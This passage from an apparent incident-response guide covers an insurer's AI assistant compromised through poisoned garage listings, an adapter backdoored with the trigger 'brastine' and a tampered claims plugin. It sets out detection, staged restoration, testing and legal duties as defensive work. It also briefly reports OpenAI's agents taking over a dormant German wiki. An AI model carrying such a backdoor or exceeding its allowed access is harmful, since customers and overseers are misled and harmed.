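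The most promising approaches tell people where to look for errors or make checking easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. In one study, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three fields. Few of the studies tested an organization's own assistant, so the insurer should try its notices on volunteers during a drill and count how many call before they book the wrong garage.

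The insurer's link must open the published policy instead of the copy in the index, because a customer who checks a false answer against the poisoned document that produced it will find that they match.

These results also rule out keeping the full service running under a warning. With 2% of answers corrupted, the warning would have to make 70% of the customers who received a corrupted answer disregard it before full service became better than a shutdown. Matching the reduced service would require 89%, assuming the warning deterred nobody from using a correct answer. No warning in these experiments came close. A warning is also not a dependable legal defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

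### Telling customers while the attacker is still active

Security staff often want to say as little as possible until they have shut the attacker out. The attacker can read a public notice and may respond by deleting evidence or switching to a route that nobody has found. NCSC New Zealand advises organizations to assume that an incident is continuing until they know otherwise.

Delay also harms customers, who keep handing over their cars at the false garage while the insurer stays silent. The same guide reports that people are more likely to protect themselves when they know about a real incident, and less likely to trust an organization if they first hear about it from the media.

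The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the attacker can use the public assistant too. If he asks it for a garage and his firm no longer appears, he knows that someone has found the listing. Saying nothing about a visible change mainly leaves honest customers uninformed. The insurer can therefore announce at once what customers can already see and what they need to know to avoid a loss. It can withhold how it detected the attack, what it is still watching and which weaknesses remain open.

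| Information | When to tell customers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments are off and some garages are missing | At once | Anyone who uses the assistant can see it |
| Call before using a garage the assistant named | At once | It prevents further losses |
| The name of the attacker's firm | At once to customers sent there; publicly when the evidence is firm | An honest firm could suffer from a mistake |
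| Whether the attacker took personal data | When evidence supports a statement; until then, that staff are investigating | A denial may prove false |
| The flaw in the claims plugin | After the repair | Others could exploit it |
| How staff found the listings and what they monitor | After the attacker has lost access | He could avoid detection |

Some details are useful to both customers and the attacker. Customers need to know which period the warning covers, but the exact date of the first false listing would show the attacker how much staff have worked out. The notice therefore starts the period on 1 February, three weeks before that date. This hides what staff have found and also protects customers if the attack began earlier than staff think, though it means some unnecessary calls for the insurer.

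The insurer should give each item it withholds an owner and a date for reconsidering it, or information withheld temporarily can stay unpublished for months. If customers would have to act on a detail to avoid serious harm, the insurer should publish it even if doing so somewhat hinders the investigation.

When an organization discovers an incident that puts people's data at high risk but that the public hasn't noticed, NCSC New Zealand recommends telling those affected immediately, then waiting at least one business day before approaching the media. That delay makes sense for a press release, but the notice on the chat page shouldn't wait, because it warns people who are about to choose a garage. The insurer must also contact the customers who received false answers, though some of them may see the notice first.

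British organizations must report a notifiable breach of personal data to the regulator without undue delay and within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, as the NCSC reminds chief executives. EU law sets the same limit. A confidential report to a regulator doesn't require the insurer to publish the same details.

### Handing questions to people

The parcel company DPD still had staff to answer customers in January 2024, when a fault, rather than an attack, made its chatbot swear at a customer and write a poem about its own uselessness. DPD blamed an error after a system update and said it had immediately disabled the AI element, according to Fortune (2024). *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* (Gregory, 2024) reported that the company disabled only part of the chatbot service. DPD had been running the AI alongside human customer service, according to a statement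 in IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*.

An operator that removes its AI needs enough people to do the extra work. If 300 of the insurer's 1,000 hourly questions go to staff and each takes ten minutes, staff will have 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to fully occupy 50 people. Because questions arrive day and night, the insurer would have to fill 150 eight-hour shifts a day, before allowing for breaks and illness. Meanwhile, other clerks are approving payments and checking the partner's listings.

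Suppose, for illustration, that 300 questions arrive each hour and only 40 clerks are available, who can answer 240. The queue grows by 60 an hour, so after eight hours 480 customers are waiting. A driver stranded on a motorway who joins the queue then will wait two hours, partly behind people who only want the name of a garage. The insurer should sort the questions by urgency so that clerks answer the most urgent first.

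| Situation | Questions an hour | Clerks needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is hurt, stranded or without a safe place to stay | 15 | 2.5 | Connect at once |
| The customer is about to pay, sign or miss a deadline | 45 | 7.5 | Answer within half an hour |
| A claim or repair needs a decision this week | 150 | 25 | Call back the same day |
| The customer wants only the name of a garage | 90 | 15 | Show the signed list, without a clerk |

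The signed list removes 90 questions and leaves enough work for 35 clerks. The two urgent groups need ten clerks on average, but the insurer reserves 14 because calls arrive unevenly. The other 26 make the callbacks, which need 25. With only one clerk to spare, some callbacks will slip to the next day, but stranded drivers will still get through.

Software can sort customers by asking two fixed questions: "Is anyone hurt or stranded?" and "Are you about to pay or sign anything?" Some people will exaggerate, and a clerk can move them to another group. Others will play down an emergency, so everyone needs a visible way to reach a person. A callback should move up the queue as its deadline approaches, or a steady flow of urgent calls could postpone it indefinitely.

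The assistant can shorten the calls by first collecting the customer's policy number and a description of the damage. If this cuts each call from ten minutes to seven, the remaining 210 questions need about 25 clerks instead of 35. The clerk should receive what the customer typed rather than the model's summary, which could include a false detail from an earlier answer.

### What clerks need to know

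Clerks need a fuller notice than customers do, with the name of the attacker's firm, the functions that are off, answers to common questions, and the person to call when a customer reports something new. NCSC New Zealand warns that any internal message could become public, so the notice should leave out how investigators are tracking the attacker.

Clerks also need a source of information that the attacker hasn't touched. If they look up garages in the compromised index, a customer who phones will hear the same false answer from a person and will probably trust it more. During the repair, clerks should work from the published policy wordings and the signed list.

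Training users and staff to spot the assistant's mistakes isn't enough. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those whose AI suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound suggestions.

Clerks who have relied on the assistant for years may have lost some of their own skill. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues, as summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced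 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, and the season or another change over time may have affected the results. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

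A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This trial wasn't randomized either, and it used a different measure. Its margin of error also includes a fall to about 23%, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other.

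Finding polyps on a screen is very different from interpreting an insurance policy, and neither study shows how much practice a claims clerk needs. But the insurer can measure this at low cost by sending 48 ordinary questions a day to clerks, who answer them without the assistant. The work takes eight hours, or one clerk's shift. Rotating that shift keeps more of the staff in practice, and comparing their answers with checked ones shows which subjects they have begun to forget.

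## Returning to full service and correcting earlier answers

A few weeks after the discovery, the insurer has a rebuilt index, a retrained adapter, a claims plugin on a new server and a filtered set of saved notes. Customers still use the reduced service, and clerks approve every payment. The insurer must decide when the repaired parts are fit to serve customers and what it owes the people who received false answers. The insurer's figures are still illustrative.

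### Conditions for return

A component can return when it meets five conditions:

1. Staff have closed the route the attacker used.
2. They have rebuilt the component from known sources.
3. The original attack fails when they replay it.
4. The component passes the ordinary quality and safety tests.
5. A named person approves the return.

CoSAI recommends attempts to reproduce the attack, thorough testing before production and leadership approval at key stages, but it doesn't set pass marks.

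The first condition is hard for the insurer to meet because the attacker came in through the partner, whose systems the insurer can't inspect, but it can close the route on its own side. A clerk now confirms every new garage and every changed bank account before a listing enters the index, and invoices arrive on a separate machine that can't write to the plugin's code.

Before replaying the attack against the repaired component, staff run it against the quarantined one as a control, in a closed test copy, to confirm that it still works there. If it doesn't, the replay is faulty, and its failure against the repaired component would not show that the repair worked. Staff should also vary the attack, since a fix may block only the original version.

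| Component | Rebuilt from | Attack to replay | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Ten-day-old copy, later changes from the two trusted sources, checked partner listings | Send the false listings through a test feed | The listings wait for a clerk and no search returns them |
| Adapter | Base model and 47,000 conversations, none from the partner | Ask claim questions containing "brastine" and near-variants | The assistant asks for photographs every time |
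| Claims plugin | Checked source code with the flaw fixed | Repeat the attacker's requests to the invoice connection | The code doesn't change and a test payment reaches the right account |
| Agent memory | Ten-day-old copy and recent notes of known origin | Show the model a false listing, then open a new session | The assistant doesn't repeat the garage's name |

The person who approves the return to full service should not be the engineer who made the repair. The approver records the evidence for the decision and what finding would reverse it, as with the order to switch off.

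### The order of return

The insurer brings back one component at a time so staff know where to look if something goes wrong. Answers about cover come first, then garage names, then payments. Each component goes through four stages.

In the first, staff send a few thousand logged questions through the repaired service offline, with a dummy bank in place of the real one. Clerks judge the answers, because the model may word a correct answer differently each time and comparing the new text with the old wouldn't work. Staff should replay only the opening question of each conversation, since later turns may already contain the attacker's garage.

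The second stage is parallel running, which engineers often call shadow running. Live questions go to both services, but customers see only the reduced service's answers. Staff compare the two sets of answers. The repaired service must not pay anyone or write notes at this stage, or a hidden test could have real effects.

Parallel running can't show how customers respond to the new answers, because they are still replying to the old ones. In the third stage, often called a canary release, the repaired service answers 1% of customers. The insurer assigns customers rather than individual questions to the repaired service, so that nobody switches services mid-conversation.

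If nothing goes wrong, staff increase the share of customers on the repaired service in steps, perhaps to 10%, then half, then everyone. They keep the reduced mode ready throughout and agree in advance on what would make them move customers back to it.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The attacker's garage, account number or trigger word appears in an answer | Switch the function off again |
| The plugin sends the bank an account number that doesn't match the garage's checked record | Reject the payment and stop the plugin |
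| A customer sees another customer's data | Show fixed pages to everyone |
| Clerks find more wrong answers than the test plan allows | Return that function to reduced mode |
| Complaints about one subject rise | Hold the share where it is and read a sample |

### How OpenAI restored ChatGPT in March 2023

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in stages in March 2023, after a fault rather than an attack. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that a server change at 1 a.m. Pacific time on a Monday triggered a bug in an open-source library that fetched stored user data. When software cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the stray reply was of the expected type, it looked valid even though it belonged to someone else. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI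 took ChatGPT offline.

OpenAI's status log, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), shows that service returned in stages. Engineers reported the cause at 11:58 a.m. Pacific time and began gradually rolling out a fix at 1:12 p.m. An hour later the service was back, but without conversation history. The service reached all users at 7:54 p.m., nearly 12 hours after the main outage began, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is down OpenAI is working on a fix* (2023). Conversation history returned later, except for a few hours' worth.

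Restoring chat before history was sensible, because history was where the titles had leaked. The order may not have been a deliberate precaution, though, since according to the log, engineers were trying to repair a loss of history.

Further investigation found a more serious leak. During a nine-hour window, the bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their data seen by someone else. It combined several data sources to identify those affected and notified them. It also improved its logs so that it could confirm the bug had stopped, and added a check that stored data belongs to the user who asked for it. The insurer's check on account numbers at the bank is similar, because it works even if the repair has failed.

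### What a clean test can prove

The 3/n rule of thumb from the first hour follows from a short calculation. Suppose each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

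At 1% of live traffic, or ten questions an hour, the 500 clean trials needed for the 0.6% limit on answers take 50 hours. The plugin makes only 40 payments an hour, so at 1% of those, the 50,000 clean trials needed for the 0.006% limit on payments would take about 14 years.

The insurer can get its 500 answers much sooner from parallel running, which uses all the traffic. For payments, reducing the possible harm would be better than trying to prove such a low rate. The limit is strict because one corrupted instruction could misdirect a whole run of payments and cost 50,000 euros. If a check outside the plugin rejected any account that isn't on the insurer's own records and approved each payment separately, the worst likely error would be one payment of about 900 euros to a genuine garage that isn't owed it. The limit would then rise to 3/900, or 0.33%, which needs 900 clean trials. The clerks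 already approve 40 payments an hour, so staff could compare the plugin's drafts with 900 of theirs in less than a day.

A test that allows no failures can also reject a good component. If the new adapter gets 0.3% of answers wrong, as the poisoned one did on ordinary questions, it has only a 22% chance of answering 500 in a row correctly. A larger test can allow for ordinary mistakes. Six wrong answers in 2,000 put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.59%, just under the 0.6% threshold.

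Staff have to choose the number of trials before they see the results. Suppose they plan 500 trials, find one error and add 290 more, because one error in 790 would also meet the limit. An adapter with a true error rate of 0.6% would then have about a 7.5% chance of passing, instead of 5%. The trials must also be independent. Five hundred versions of the question about dented cars mostly retrieve the same few chunks, so they test little of the rest of the index.

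Random trials are a poor way to find a rare trigger. Suppose the attacker planted a second trigger word that nobody has found, and it appears in one question in a million. A sample of 500 questions has a 0.05% chance of containing it, and a sample of 50,000 has about a 5% chance. If staff thought there was a 10% chance of such a backdoor before the test, they should still think the chance is just under 10% after 500 clean answers. The attacker also has no reason to type the word during a test.

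Evidence of origin has to fill this gap. The new adapter's training data excludes everything from the partner, and most of the rest matches a signed copy from three months earlier, so a second trigger would have needed another way in. If that evidence lowers the chance of a backdoor from 10% to 1%, random testing would need 2.4 million clean questions to lower it as much, which is 100 days of the insurer's entire traffic. Evidence of origin can also be wrong, for example if the attacker reached the signing key or the base model's supplier. The insurer therefore needs both evidence of origin and random testing, plus the targeted tests with "brastine". Even a hundred targeted trials are informative, because a working backdoor should respond to most of them.

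### Returning too early and never returning

On the insurer's figures, returning to full service while 2% of answers are still corrupted costs 8,925 euros an hour compared with the reduced service. Staying in reduced service after a successful repair costs 900 euros an hour, or about 150,000 a week. Returning is therefore worthwhile once the chance of a remaining fault falls below about 9%, the same figure that justified switching in the first hour. Keeping only 1% of customers on the repaired service while staff gather evidence limits the loss from a missed fault to about 89 euros an hour.

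A fault can also return after a successful repair. According to xAI, this happened with Grok's outdated instructions in July 2025. The insurer should keep the replayed attacks in its regular tests and run them before every release.

The opposite error, leaving the service in its reduced state indefinitely, is easier to miss because nothing dramatic happens. Complaints fade as customers stop asking for payments through the assistant. The clerks' extra shifts become part of the budget, and the engineers move to other work. The public keeps using the earlier adapter, which is less resistant to forbidden requests. CoSAI recommends a review within one to two weeks of an incident's resolution, so an incident that never formally ends may never get one.

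It helps to give every degraded mode an expiry date, perhaps two weeks out, when a named manager has to end the mode or renew it and give a reason. If the only reason is that nobody has run the tests, the manager can assign someone to run them. Sometimes the change should become permanent. If the signed list of garages turns out to be safer than the partner's feed and nearly as complete, the insurer should adopt it as the normal design, with an owner and a budget.

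### Correcting earlier answers

Correction of earlier answers begins on the ninth day and runs alongside the repair, because a customer whose car is at the false garage can't wait for a new adapter.

Staff search the logs for answers that drew on a false listing, and for every payment and saved note that followed. At a 2% rate, the assistant gave about 4,320 corrupted answers in the nine days. Suppose they went to 3,600 customers. If the logs didn't show which documents each answer used, the insurer would have to contact everyone who had asked about repairs, most of whom would have received correct answers.

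Staff then rank the cases by how serious the harm is, whether they can still prevent it and how soon it will happen.

| Case | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The car is at the firm or has a booking there | 40 customers | Telephone today and arrange another garage |
| The firm has finished a repair | 160 customers | Telephone today, inspect the car and refund the customer |
| The plugin paid the attacker's account | 14 payments | Pay the honest garage and ask the bank to return the money |
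| The adapter approved a claim containing "brastine" | 12 claims | Hold payment and investigate |
| The assistant named the firm but the customer shows no sign of using it | 3,400 customers | Send a written correction |

The finished repairs take priority over the stolen payments because a badly repaired brake could injure someone. Ten clerks can make the 200 telephone calls in a little over three hours, at ten minutes a call. The 12 claims need to be handled differently from the rest because the claimants may be working with the attacker.

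A correction should identify the wrong answer: "On 26 February our assistant told you that this garage was approved. It is not. Please don't take your car there." A general statement that some answers may have been inaccurate leaves customers to guess whether theirs were affected. The operator should contact them by telephone, post or email, because they may never open the chat page again.

The insurer can reverse some harm by refunding a bill, moving a booking or accepting a late claim from a customer who received the wrong deadline. After a leak of personal data, it can only tell the person what leaked and help with the consequences.

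False answers also remain in copies. For example, a clerk may have pasted the service's summary of a conversation into a claim ticket, which another program then used in a monthly report. Searching by the firm's name finds some of these copies, and searching by conversation number finds more if each copy includes the number. In claim records, staff should mark the false statement and link the correction to it, since deleting it could destroy evidence or leave a later decision unexplained.

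The insurer removes all 4,320 answers, and any summaries of them, from the training data for its next adapter, because a model may learn a false statement even if a note beside it says that it is false. CoSAI recommends tracking which user inputs enter training sets, and this tracking makes the removal possible. Staff should also check the test questions. If a clerk accepted a false answer as correct during the nine days and it became the expected answer to a test question, the repaired assistant will fail that question for giving the right answer.

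### Reporting duties and liability

The altered plugin could read claim files, so the insurer may have a personal data breach to report even before it knows whether the attacker copied any. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets a 72-hour limit for telling the regulator, which probably runs from when staff found the altered code, not when a clerk noticed the false garage. The insurer must also tell the people concerned without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. CoSAI adds that financial firms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, that all 50 US states have their own breach laws, and that organizations need legal advice on which apply.

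*Article 73* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as they establish that the system caused it or probably did. They must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An operator that rebuilds its parts separately and quarantines the compromised ones should find this rule easier to follow.

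Article 73 probably has no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and Article 73 has no later date of its own. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the July amendments left the date unchanged for duties they don't specifically address. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that define those systems until at least December 2027. The later date for Article 73 is an inference from how the articles fit together, so a provider should ask a lawyer before relying on it. Even once those rules apply, Article 73 probably won't cover the insurer's assistant.

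The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports from covered providers as an early warning system. Under the draft, providers should send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A provider that never ended its reduced mode might have to keep sending updates. Under the amendments, reports go to the EU's AI Office when the system's provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. An insurer that rents its base model would report to a national authority instead.

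Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, which already applies. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI made to the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis doubts that the event met the Act's definition of a serious incident, and notes that under the industry code OpenAI signed, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

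Liability to customers depends mostly on older law. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot told a customer that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to ask before travelling. The tribunal applied ordinary principles of care and reliance and found negligent misrepresentation. A legal analysis on Mondaq cautions that this Canadian small-claims decision doesn't bind American courts. It also argues that even if a chatbot has no authority to change a policy, the organization may still have to investigate the error, find out whether other users were affected and put right the harm.

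According to the same analysis, a search for false answers would miss cases in which a customer types "That transfer was not mine" and receives an accurate reply, but the message never reaches the staff who handle disputes. Under US Regulation E, a qualifying spoken or written notice of an error in an electronic transfer starts a formal process at the bank. Whether a chat message counts depends on its content and the bank's procedures. Regulation Z generally requires written notice of a credit billing error at a designated address within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. A customer may miss that deadline if the chatbot says it has opened a dispute. Operators should therefore search both customers' messages and the assistant's replies, including messages and replies from the weeks of reduced service, and pass any dispute or complaint to a person while the customer can still meet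 the deadline.
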